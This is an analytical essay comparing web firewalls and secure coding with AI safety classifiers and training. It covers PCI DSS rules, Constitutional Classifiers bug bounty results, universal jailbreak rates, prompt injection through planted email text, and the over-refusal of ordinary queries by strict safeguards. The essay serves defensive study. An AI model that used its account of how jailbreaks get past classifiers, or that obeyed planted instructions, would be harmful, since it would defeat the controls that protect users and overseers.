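Version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022, moved the old choice to Requirement 6.4.1 and added Requirement 6.4.2 to replace it. The new requirement "removes the option" of assessing the application instead of filtering its traffic (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes*, 2022).

| Requirement | Compulsory | What the business had to do |
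|---|---|---|
| 6.6, original wording | After 30 June 2008 | Have specialists review all custom code, or install an application-layer firewall |
| 6.4.1 | Until 31 March 2025 | Have specialists assess the application at least once a year and after significant changes, and correct every flaw; or install an automated solution |
| 6.4.2 | After 31 March 2025 | Install an automated solution |

The requirement in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is less strict than vendors' summaries might suggest. A business needs "an automated technical solution" that continually detects and prevents web attacks. The solution must stand in front of the application, use up-to-date rules and keep audit logs. It must also either block attacks or raise an alert "that is immediately investigated". The Council gives a WAF as an example but doesn't require one.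 Its guidance on the previous requirement also accepts protection that runs inside the application, the kind Vercel added against React2Shell.

A WAF that never blocks anything can therefore comply if someone investigates its alerts immediately. This would be hard for the organisations in Grady and DeMattia's survey, which received an average of 53 alerts a day from their web security tools. The Council sets no minimum detection rate, so an assessor who checks the settings and logs may confirm that the WAF is running without finding out how many attacks it misses.

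The Core Rule Set's developers used to label individual rules with the parts of PCI DSS that each supported. CRS (2025) reports that they removed the labels because a rigid mapping had become impractical and "potentially misleading". They now describe how the rules as a whole help with Requirement 6.4.2.

The PCI Security Standards Council has made the filter compulsory, but it still requires businesses to secure the software itself. They must develop custom software in ways that prevent common attacks, including SQL injection, and review it before release. They must also install patches for critical flaws within a month. Version 4.0 had extended that deadline to high-security patches, but the June 2024 text applies it only to critical ones. The secure development rules don't cover software bought from somebody else, so the filter and the patching deadline matter more for that software.

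The Council's position is now close to what Ristić recommended in 2008. The standard includes no evidence that the old choice left businesses less safe, so the change shows what the card industry came to prefer but is weak evidence that filters work.

### One query written two ways

Supporters of fixing the application can point to a repair that makes filtering for SQL injection largely unnecessary. Suppose the bookshop's search page builds its command by joining pieces of text:

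```
query = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)
```

When a customer enters O'Reilly, the database receives this:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Reilly'
```

The apostrophe again ends the name too early. With a parameterised query, the developer writes this instead:

```
query = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?"
database.run(query, name)
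```

The database now works out the structure of the command before it uses the name. The question mark stands for a single value, which the database will compare with the author column. Whatever the customer enters becomes that value, so an apostrophe is just another character. The database looks for an author called O'Reilly and finds the books.

The repair doesn't have to recognise attacks, so it avoids the trade-off that a WAF operator faces when setting a threshold. It removes both the false positive on O'Reilly and the false negative on a disguised attack. Encoding the attack differently doesn't help either, because the value can't become part of the command however it is decoded.

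In a parameterised query, a question mark can stand for a value but not for a column name, so if customers can choose how to sort the results, the developer has to check their choice against a list of permitted columns. Parameterising a query also doesn't check whether a customer is allowed to see the order they look up.

The larger difficulty is that developers have to use it every time. If an application contains 1,000 queries and its developers write each one safely with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of at least one unsafe query is

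$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

The popular database MySQL has supported such queries since 2004, yet SQL injection was still on MITRE's 2023 list of the most stubborn software weaknesses, as CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) points out.

### Making the mistake hard to write

Google's answer was to stop relying on developers to remember every precaution. Christoph Kern, a security engineer there, argues in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that training, code review and testing reduce mistakes but can't eliminate them in a large program. Such a program has hundreds or thousands of risky places, and a mistake in any one of them is enough to create a vulnerability. An interviewer for OpenSSF observed that people had "thrown WAFs" at injection flaws and asked Kern for the right fix. He blamed the database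 interfaces that programmers use, which accept any text and leave the programmer to make sure it is safe.

Google changed the interface to its Spanner database so that its internal developers can't send ordinary text as a query. They have to supply a type of value called a TrustedSqlString, which they can build only from trusted sources, such as text that a programmer wrote directly into the program. If a developer tries to join the customer's search term to the command, as in the first version above, the program won't compile, so it never reaches the website.

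Google did much the same for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets hostile code into a page that other people view. About ten years earlier, Google tended to find tens of these flaws a year in each large, complex application, such as Gmail. By 2024, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* puts the number in the low single digits for all applications built on the new frameworks combined. Nobody had ever reported such a flaw in the web version of Google Photos, and SQL injection had become "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

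These are Google's own figures, without a comparison group, and the later one covers only applications built on the new frameworks. Some of the remaining risk comes from older components in those applications that Google hasn't yet converted. Both figures count only the flaws that someone found. But a fall from tens per application to a handful overall is hard to explain by less careful searching, especially at a company that pays outsiders to report flaws. Kern's later article, *Safe Coding*, claims similar success and connects the approach to Rust, a programming language that prevents many errors in how programs use memory.

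The cost appears modest for a company of Google's size. A small team maintains the safe interfaces and helps many thousands of developers use them. A company with a few programmers can also benefit if it builds its site on a framework with safe defaults, although it depends on the framework's maintainers to provide them.

Government agencies have tried to spread this approach. In November 2023, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began a series of "secure by design" alerts about flaws that manufacturers know how to prevent, such as default passwords and SQL injection. In the SQL injection alert, CISA and the FBI asked senior executives to order a formal review of their companies' code and to make parameterised queries the default for their developers. They rejected cleaning up dangerous input inside the application as "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale". The alert doesn't mention WAFs,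 but a WAF has the same weakness when it looks for dangerous text from outside the application.

There is much less evidence that the wider industry has improved. The alerts are voluntary, and the one on SQL injection doesn't report how often the flaw occurs. Google's *Secure by Design* notes that MITRE ranks cross-site scripting as the top software weakness across the industry. This suggests that most companies haven't matched Google's near-elimination of the flaw, but a ranking can't show whether the total number of flaws has fallen, because some weakness will always come first.

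### Code that the defender cannot change

The SQL injection alert followed an attack that also illustrates the case for filtering. In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p exploited SQL injection in MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. Progress could have prevented the flaws with parameterised queries, but its customers couldn't rewrite the program. Until a patch arrived, they could only disconnect it or try to block the attacks.

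Old software presents a similar problem. Suppose a bank has 300 applications, written over twenty years by different suppliers, some of which have closed. Google's method would require the bank to obtain and rewrite a great deal of code. A small security team could put a filter in front of all 300 within months, without understanding how each one works. Both methods let a few specialists protect software written by many people, but only an organisation that controls its code can use safe interfaces.

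Even organisations that control their code can be slow to repair it. WhiteHat Security, Grossman's company, tested tens of thousands of websites belonging to more than 650 organisations. It found that companies took an average of 193 days to fix a flaw in 2012, according to Softpedia's *WhiteHat Security has published its Website Security Statistics Report* (2013). The average site had 56 serious flaws, and WhiteHat Security (2013) reported that owners had resolved 61% of them, which would leave about 22 per site. If the 193-day average covers only flaws that owners eventually fixed, the average flaw stayed open even longer.

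That figure is old, and it is an average, so a few very slow repairs can raise it a lot. Verizon's more recent median, for flaws in a large range of existing products, is much shorter at 43 days. Attackers began to use React2Shell within hours, so either delay gives them plenty of time.

Filters also keep records. Ordinary web server logs usually contain the address of each page a visitor requested but not what the visitor typed into a form. A WAF can record the rest of a suspicious request, which may help a security team work out whether anybody exploited a flaw before it became public. These records remain useful after the developers have fixed the application. However, the operator has to mask passwords and card numbers in the log so that attackers have less reason to steal it.

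### When companies stopped trusting the inside

Companies had a related argument about their internal networks. For years they put firewalls at the border and trusted the computers inside. In 2004, a group of corporate security chiefs formed the Jericho Forum to challenge this arrangement. Staff worked from laptops outside the office, and suppliers needed access to systems inside it, so the border had more and more openings. An intruder who got through one could often reach much of the network.

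The Forum called the decline of the border "de-perimeterisation". It argued that each system, and even each piece of data, should be able to protect itself. But it accepted that border firewalls could still provide basic protection, such as keeping out unwanted traffic, as long as the systems behind them didn't depend on it.

Google put a version of this into practice after discovering a serious intrusion in late 2009. In its BeyondCorp system, which it described publicly in 2014, being in a Google office gives an employee no special access to internal applications. Google decides whether an employee can use a particular application based on who they are and which device they are using. To identify devices, it keeps an inventory of them and issues each one a certificate.

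Google still kept a checkpoint in front of its applications. Employees reach them through an internet-facing proxy that encrypts the connection, checks permission and absorbs attempts to overload the service. Google therefore moved the edge from the border of the office network to the front of each application. The checkpoint mainly verifies the person and the device, while a WAF mainly looks for attacks in the text of a request.

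A bookshop can't put its public search page behind BeyondCorp's access checks, because it wants strangers to visit. BeyondCorp also leaves any SQL injection flaw in the application. Fewer people can reach the flaw, but an employee, or somebody who has taken over an employee's laptop, can still exploit it. Access checks and parameterised queries therefore complement each other, because the checks limit who can attempt an attack and the queries stop the attempt from working.

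### Do filters make people slower to fix things?

Critics of filters often worry that people who feel protected will postpone repairs. The old Requirement 6.6 gave businesses a direct incentive to do so, because those that bought a WAF didn't have to pay for the specialist review. There is little evidence on whether WAFs have this effect in general.

The closest thing to a test also comes from WhiteHat, which surveyed its customers about their security practices in 2013 and compared the answers with the flaws it had found on their sites.

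| Practice | Organisations that used it | Number of flaws | Time to fix | Share of flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF in some state of deployment | 55% | 11% more | 8% slower | 7% lower |
| Some static code analysis | 39% | 15% more | 26% slower | 4% lower |

The most likely explanation for both rows is that organisations with complicated or badly written sites buy more security tools. If the WAF figures in the first row proved the critics' claim that filters make people careless, the figures in the second row would prove that using tools to search source code for mistakes makes people much slower to fix them. WhiteHat Security itself cautiously concluded that following best practice doesn't necessarily lead to better security.

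The survey also covered only 76 organisations, about 42 with a WAF and 34 without, so a few unusually slow companies could account for an 8% difference. WhiteHat Security, which called the results "deeply head scratching", sold security assessments that competed with WAFs under the old Requirement 6.6, so it had a commercial reason to notice results that made WAFs look bad.

Even if WAFs did cause the delay, their owners could still be better off. Suppose attacks arrive at a steady rate and a filter blocks a share *f* of them. If a repair takes *T* days without the filter and *T′* days with it, the filter leads to more successful attacks only when

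$$(1-f)\,T'>T,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{T'}{T}>\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

A filter that blocks 80% of attacks would do net harm only if it made repairs take more than five times as long. With the 8% delay in WhiteHat's survey, a filter would do more good than harm if it blocked more than about 7% of attacks. If it had somehow also caused the 11% increase in flaws, it would need to block about 17%. Accounting for the lower share of flaws fixed would raise that threshold further.

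This calculation is too generous because it treats all attackers alike. A persistent attacker may eventually find a bypass, and a slower repair allows more time to find one.

Filters could also speed up repairs. A security team has a better argument for repairing a page if it can show managers a log of attacks on that page rather than only a theoretical warning. A good study of whether filters speed up or delay repairs would compare how quickly organisations that received a virtual patch at different times installed the real one. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that filters discourage fixing is unproven but plausible, especially where a rule lets the filter replace the fix.

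### Classifiers as a required safeguard

AI companies have written safety frameworks in which filters help to satisfy a requirement, somewhat as a WAF does under PCI DSS, though this comparison is an inference. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were for models that might substantially help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was such a model and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The protections included classifiers that checked prompts and answers in real time, monitoring, a bounty programme for jailbreaks and tighter security for the model's weights.

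The policy behind ASL-3 required several layers of safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, but let Anthropic choose the layers. Classifiers became part of compliance because Anthropic relied on them in arguing that it had met the standard. Requiring safeguards that withstand attack is better than requiring a classifier, since a developer could meet the second requirement with a classifier that misses most attacks. It is also harder to check, because somebody has to judge how persistent the testers were and what counts as withstanding them.

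PCI DSS has an advantage in who checks compliance. The card companies impose the standard on other businesses, and an assessor can inspect a WAF's settings and logs. Anthropic wrote its own policy and can change it, as it did in February 2026 when it reorganised the policy around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Its August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards shows that it still relies on classifiers, but outsiders now have to use those reports to judge how much of its safety case depends on the classifiers. They would need figures that Requirement 6.4.2 leaves out, on how much misuse the filter lets through and how quickly the company responds when somebody gets past it.

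Kern's recent work on AI agents also combines filters with other controls, although he argued strongly for designing flaws out of web applications. His 2025 paper with Díaz and Olive, listed on Google Research's *Christoph Kern* page, proposes combining fixed security controls with defences that use a model's own reasoning. Each agent would have an identifiable human controller and carefully limited powers, and people would be able to observe its plans and actions. The limits on its powers most resemble a safe interface, because ordinary code can enforce them whatever text the model has read.

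## Whether training a model is like fixing an application

Safety training is like fixing an application because both change the system itself, so some protection remains when an attacker gets past the filter. However, a developer can't make the same promises after training a model as after fixing an application.

### A repair and a tendency

Once the bookshop's developer parameterises the search query, the fix works even for text nobody has thought of yet, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code.

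With safety training, the developer has to hope that refusals learned from a collection of harmful examples extend to similar requests. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to the prompt *x*. Training lowers the average of *h* over the developer's collection of examples, *D*, while an attacker looks for the prompt where *h* is highest:

$$\text{developer: lower } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[h(x)]\qquad\text{attacker: find } \max_x h(x).$$

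For the repaired search page, the equivalent of *h* is zero for every input, so the average and the maximum are both zero. For a trained model, the average can be far below the maximum. If one prompt in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average is 0.01% and the maximum is 100%.

Testing has the same limitation. If a model refuses all of 3,000 randomly chosen harmful prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. The result doesn't apply to kinds of prompt that the testers left out.

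A developer who learns of a failure can add it to the training examples, and the model will probably refuse that prompt afterwards. But the same weights produce all its answers, so the change can affect other subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that in long conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single prompts, with the decline mainly on illegal substances. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so these results don't show what caused the declines. Software updates can bring back old flaws too, but a test can usually establish whether a known flaw is present.

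### Why prompt injection may have no repair

In his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data because it predicts the next token from a single sequence. The developer's instructions and the text of a job applicant's CV are both part of that sequence, and the model processes them with the same mechanism. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

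He lists three remedies that researchers are working on: detecting injected instructions, training the model to give priority to the real ones, and marking which parts of the prompt are data. Each makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but none creates an enforced boundary between instructions and data. On this argument, training the model is no closer to a parameterised query than putting a classifier in front of it.

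David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program of this kind, but David C thinks a language model will remain confusable. He therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what it can do. One proposal is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger couldn't use. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

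His conclusion is a cautious prediction about models that work as current ones do, and a new design with an enforced boundary would change it. He may be too optimistic in describing SQL injection as now rare in websites, since MITRE still listed it among the most stubborn weaknesses in 2023.

### Misuse has no boundary to restore

David C writes only about prompt injection, so extending his argument to misuse is an inference. If engineers did build a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, a command hidden in a CV would no longer work. The separation wouldn't stop a user who asked for help with a weapon, because that request is a genuine instruction and the model doesn't malfunction when it answers.

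Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as Mythos without its extra safeguards. The safeguards restrict access to an ability that the model still has and other customers want to use.

The closest equivalent to a code fix would be a model that had never learned the dangerous material. No prompt could then retrieve it, although a capable model might work some of it out from related knowledge. The developer would also take that knowledge away from people who need it for legitimate work. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5's security classifiers has a "high-risk dual use" category for tasks that are legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing them. The developer can't find out who that is by retraining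 the model or by adding a classifier.

David C's warning about blocking known phrases applies equally to misuse, since a user can reword a harmful request in too many ways to list. His advice on limiting damage applies only in part, because ordinary code can stop a model from scanning somebody else's network but can't take back information a user has already read.

What a model should refuse also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had enabled a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could. The same jailbreak today would score zero on the company's severity scale, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer therefore has to keep revising which answers a model may give, whereas the bookshop's database should never run a visitor's text as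 a command.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

If neither training nor filtering is guaranteed to stop misuse, the choice between them depends on how much each one stops and what drawbacks it has. The most detailed tests come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, the researchers used a model without safety training to generate examples from the written policy described earlier. They translated and rephrased these examples and added simulated attacks before training the input and output classifiers. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. In the later part of training, its prediction is the highest estimate so far:

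$$p_t=\max_{\tau\leq t}\sigma(z_\tau),$$

where *z*<sub>τ</sub> is the score at token *τ* and *σ* converts it to a probability. This matches how the filter works in use, because the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold.

The main target was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers to make a weapon and couldn't easily tell which ones were wrong.

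Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme on HackerOne. It invited 405 people and offered each up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000. The prototype was so strict that it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance to these testers doesn't show that a usable filter could resist them.

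One report at first seemed to describe a complete success, but the result came from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. As with a WAF, the software that acts on the filter's output can fail even when that output is correct.

The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers, so about one in twenty of the attacks that beat the safety training also beat the classifiers. The 86% isn't the share of all jailbreak attempts that work, because the researchers had already removed attacks that failed against a model with no safety training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added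 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

They also tested the layers separately, on a random sample of prompts from the bounty programme.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference here, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The testers had written their prompts to get past a safety-trained model, and few would have tried the blunt requests that such a model easily refuses. Many of the prompts were altered so heavily that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer, which explains the low figure in the first row. The model also dates from 2024. Still, the classifiers stopped most of what the training missed.

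In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a similar system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could update them while a real attacker was testing the instructions.

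### The cheaper system of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues published the successor in January 2026. Its exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together, made the system harder to bypass but raised its cost by half. To reduce the cost, they put a cheap check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs *c*<sub>1</sub>, the expensive one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *q* of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

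$$C=c_1+q\,c_2.$$

In the first two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c*<sub>2</sub> set to 1, the average compute was about 0.43. The final version replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The average fell to about 0.055, which is roughly the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

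When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines its score with that of the second classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Testers tried to bypass each version for a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The first row is Anthropic's own rebuild of the 2025 design.

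| System | Relative cost | Serious bypasses found | Bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

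The amount of computing that classifiers need has fallen sharply, and the drop is easy to measure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on security is weaker because the testers found so few serious bypasses. If the final system were as easy to bypass as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious bypasses on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the older system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate, which is better evidence for the new approach in general. But the systems protected different language models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and prizes during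 testing.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no such attack exists. Nobody in the bounty programme for the two-stage version had found one either, and determined experts outside the programme later got past that version.

Anthropic's summary compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop. The two figures come from different tests, and the 2025 figure measured only the increase over the model's existing refusals. The final system's rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% of the rebuilt older system. The two intermediate versions refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

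Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% by running the classifier on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block any. WAF operators do the same when they run new rules in monitor-only mode, though the researchers don't make the comparison.

### When two layers miss the same attack

Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that they use several. Suppose trained refusals and a classifier each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss only 0.25%. In general, when each layer misses a share *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*,

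$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With *p* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. That is more than ten times the 0.25% for independent failures.

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that both layers miss | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 76% |
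| 0.5 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 1 | 5% | 99% |

If the correlation between the two layers' failures is 0.5, the second layer misses more than half of the attacks that get past the first, even though it catches 95% of attacks overall. Correlated failures are likely when one company builds both layers, because both sets of training examples may lack the same unusual kind of request.

Published measurements don't settle how large the correlation is in practice. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and external classifiers by how similarly each pair ranked attacks from least to most suspicious. Their result can't be used as *ρ* in the formula, because two classifiers could rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few. The comparison also didn't include the model's trained refusals.

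In the 2025 tests, the input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten the safety training, and the output classifier let through a quarter of the attacks that got past it. Whether that quarter is a sign of overlap with the other layers' failures depends on how many of the original attacks the output classifier would have missed by itself. If it would have missed only 5%, the overlap is strong, but if it would have missed a quarter anyway, there is no sign of overlap. A developer that wants credit for several layers should therefore report how many attacks each one misses among those that beat the others.

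Extra layers can also increase false positives. If either of two filters can block a prompt, and each wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, together they block up to 0.1% of them. Cunningham and colleagues limited this problem by combining the two filters' scores into one decision.

### Refusals and classifiers on the newest models

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 includes a test of the model without the extra safeguards that customers encounter. The model worked as an agent, able to take actions such as running code or operating a computer. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This resembles the trade-off in setting a classifier's threshold, but here it comes from the model's own behaviour.

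The product customers use also has classifiers. Anthropic considers the product's security safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five severity levels, so less serious jailbreaks may exist. Anthropic has temporarily given the classifiers a wider safety margin while it tries to reduce false positives. It appears to be relying on them to make up for weaker refusals in this area, though the card's summary doesn't describe it that way.

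A wide margin can disrupt ordinary use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter review from June 2026, Zvi estimated that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of an ordinary user's queries. This rough estimate is 100 times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their classifier, but Fable 5's safeguards covered more subjects, including computer security and the development of rival models. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a less capable model, although the same question got a normal answer a few days later. Anthropic's August update reduced the interruptions for biology.

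Zvi still thought the arrangement worthwhile, because he believed Anthropic wouldn't have released the model without it. A user who gets the weaker model 5% of the time is better off than one who gets it all the time. This argument applies well to users whose interruptions are spread across many subjects, but a biologist whose questions nearly all trigger the filter gains much less.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

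Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, has long objected to this kind of defence. Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a filter that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% until they find it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he wrote that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

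Willison (2025) argued that parameterised queries give complete protection against SQL injection when a programmer uses them correctly, in reply to the common claim that no security measure is perfect. If the programmer makes a mistake and somebody reports it, correcting the mistake restores complete protection. Retraining a classifier after a bypass gives no such assurance, because nobody knows how many other bypasses remain.

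Willison's objection is about prompt injection, where it is strongest. Suppose an assistant can read a company's email and send messages. An attacker who finds one planted instruction that the filter misses can use it against every company with the same assistant, and one success may be enough to steal a customer list. The victims didn't choose to take part and may not notice. Developers can also limit what the assistant can do instead of relying on detection.

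In 2022 he accepted that a 95% defence might be good enough for some applications, and asked whether anybody should care if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. Not caring is often reasonable for prompt injection, but in misuse the private answer is itself the danger.

Anthropic's reply concerns a different attacker, someone who wants help with a weapon. In its safeguards report, Anthropic expects this person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account, and it runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for jailbreaks that the live ones missed. Anthropic therefore defends its classifiers even though some attacks get through, because those attacks take "far more effort to discover".

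*Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simple model of why partial protection could help. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process, based on the most successful tester's results. The chance of detailed answers for all of *N* steps is then

$$0.6^N.$$

The chance of completing ten steps is about 0.6%. A filter that fails on most individual questions could still prevent most complete projects. The researchers call the model illustrative, because the steps aren't really independent or equally difficult. The calculation also assumes a single try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance of success at each step rises to 93.6%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 52%. The argument therefore depends on the developer detecting repeated attempts.

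Willison wrote in February 2025 that he was disappointed with the focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attack that answered only some of the test questions would also reveal a worrying gap. An expert who already knows most of a process might need just one answer, so Anthropic's tests are less informative about experts than about novices who need many answers.

The measured delays are also modest. The tester who found the one serious bypass of the 2026 system took 30 hours. That might discourage somebody acting on impulse, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group. The delay would matter more if the developer usually found and blocked new techniques within a few days, but the bounty results don't measure whether it does.

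### Whether refusal belongs in the model

Some researchers argue that developers should put most of their effort into the model itself. The theoretical case comes from Ball and colleagues, who describe an attacker hiding a request that only the protected model has the computing power to interpret. A model with good judgement could refuse such a request after decoding it. A model can also answer the safe part of a question and decline the rest, while a classifier usually blocks the whole exchange.

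Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so they remain when somebody downloads an openly available model and runs it without a filter. This protects against casual users, but a skilled user can retrain the model to remove the refusals. A separate classifier protects even less here, because the user can leave it out.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in November 2024, takes the opposite view. It holds that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. The paper covers a wide range of harms, including accidents and models used for unsuitable jobs, and deals mainly with businesses that build on open models. It compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a person can use well, carelessly or as a weapon. The model's original developer can't foresee every use, so each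 business needs tools such as content filters that it can adapt to its own application. The paper adds that customers of closed models usually get some of these filters with the service, whereas a business that runs an open model often has to assemble its own.

Anthropic uses both approaches and has begun to blur the distinction between them. A probe reads the model's own activations, so it is closer to Vercel's defence inside the running application than to a conventional WAF. Anthropic claims that these internal signals are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final answer, though Kramár and colleagues found that their own probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues suggest going further by feeding the classifier's signals into the process that generates the answer and training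 models to resist requests to disguise their output. However, a probe depends on one model's activations, so a developer has to retrain and retest it for each new model, whereas an external classifier can be moved with little change.
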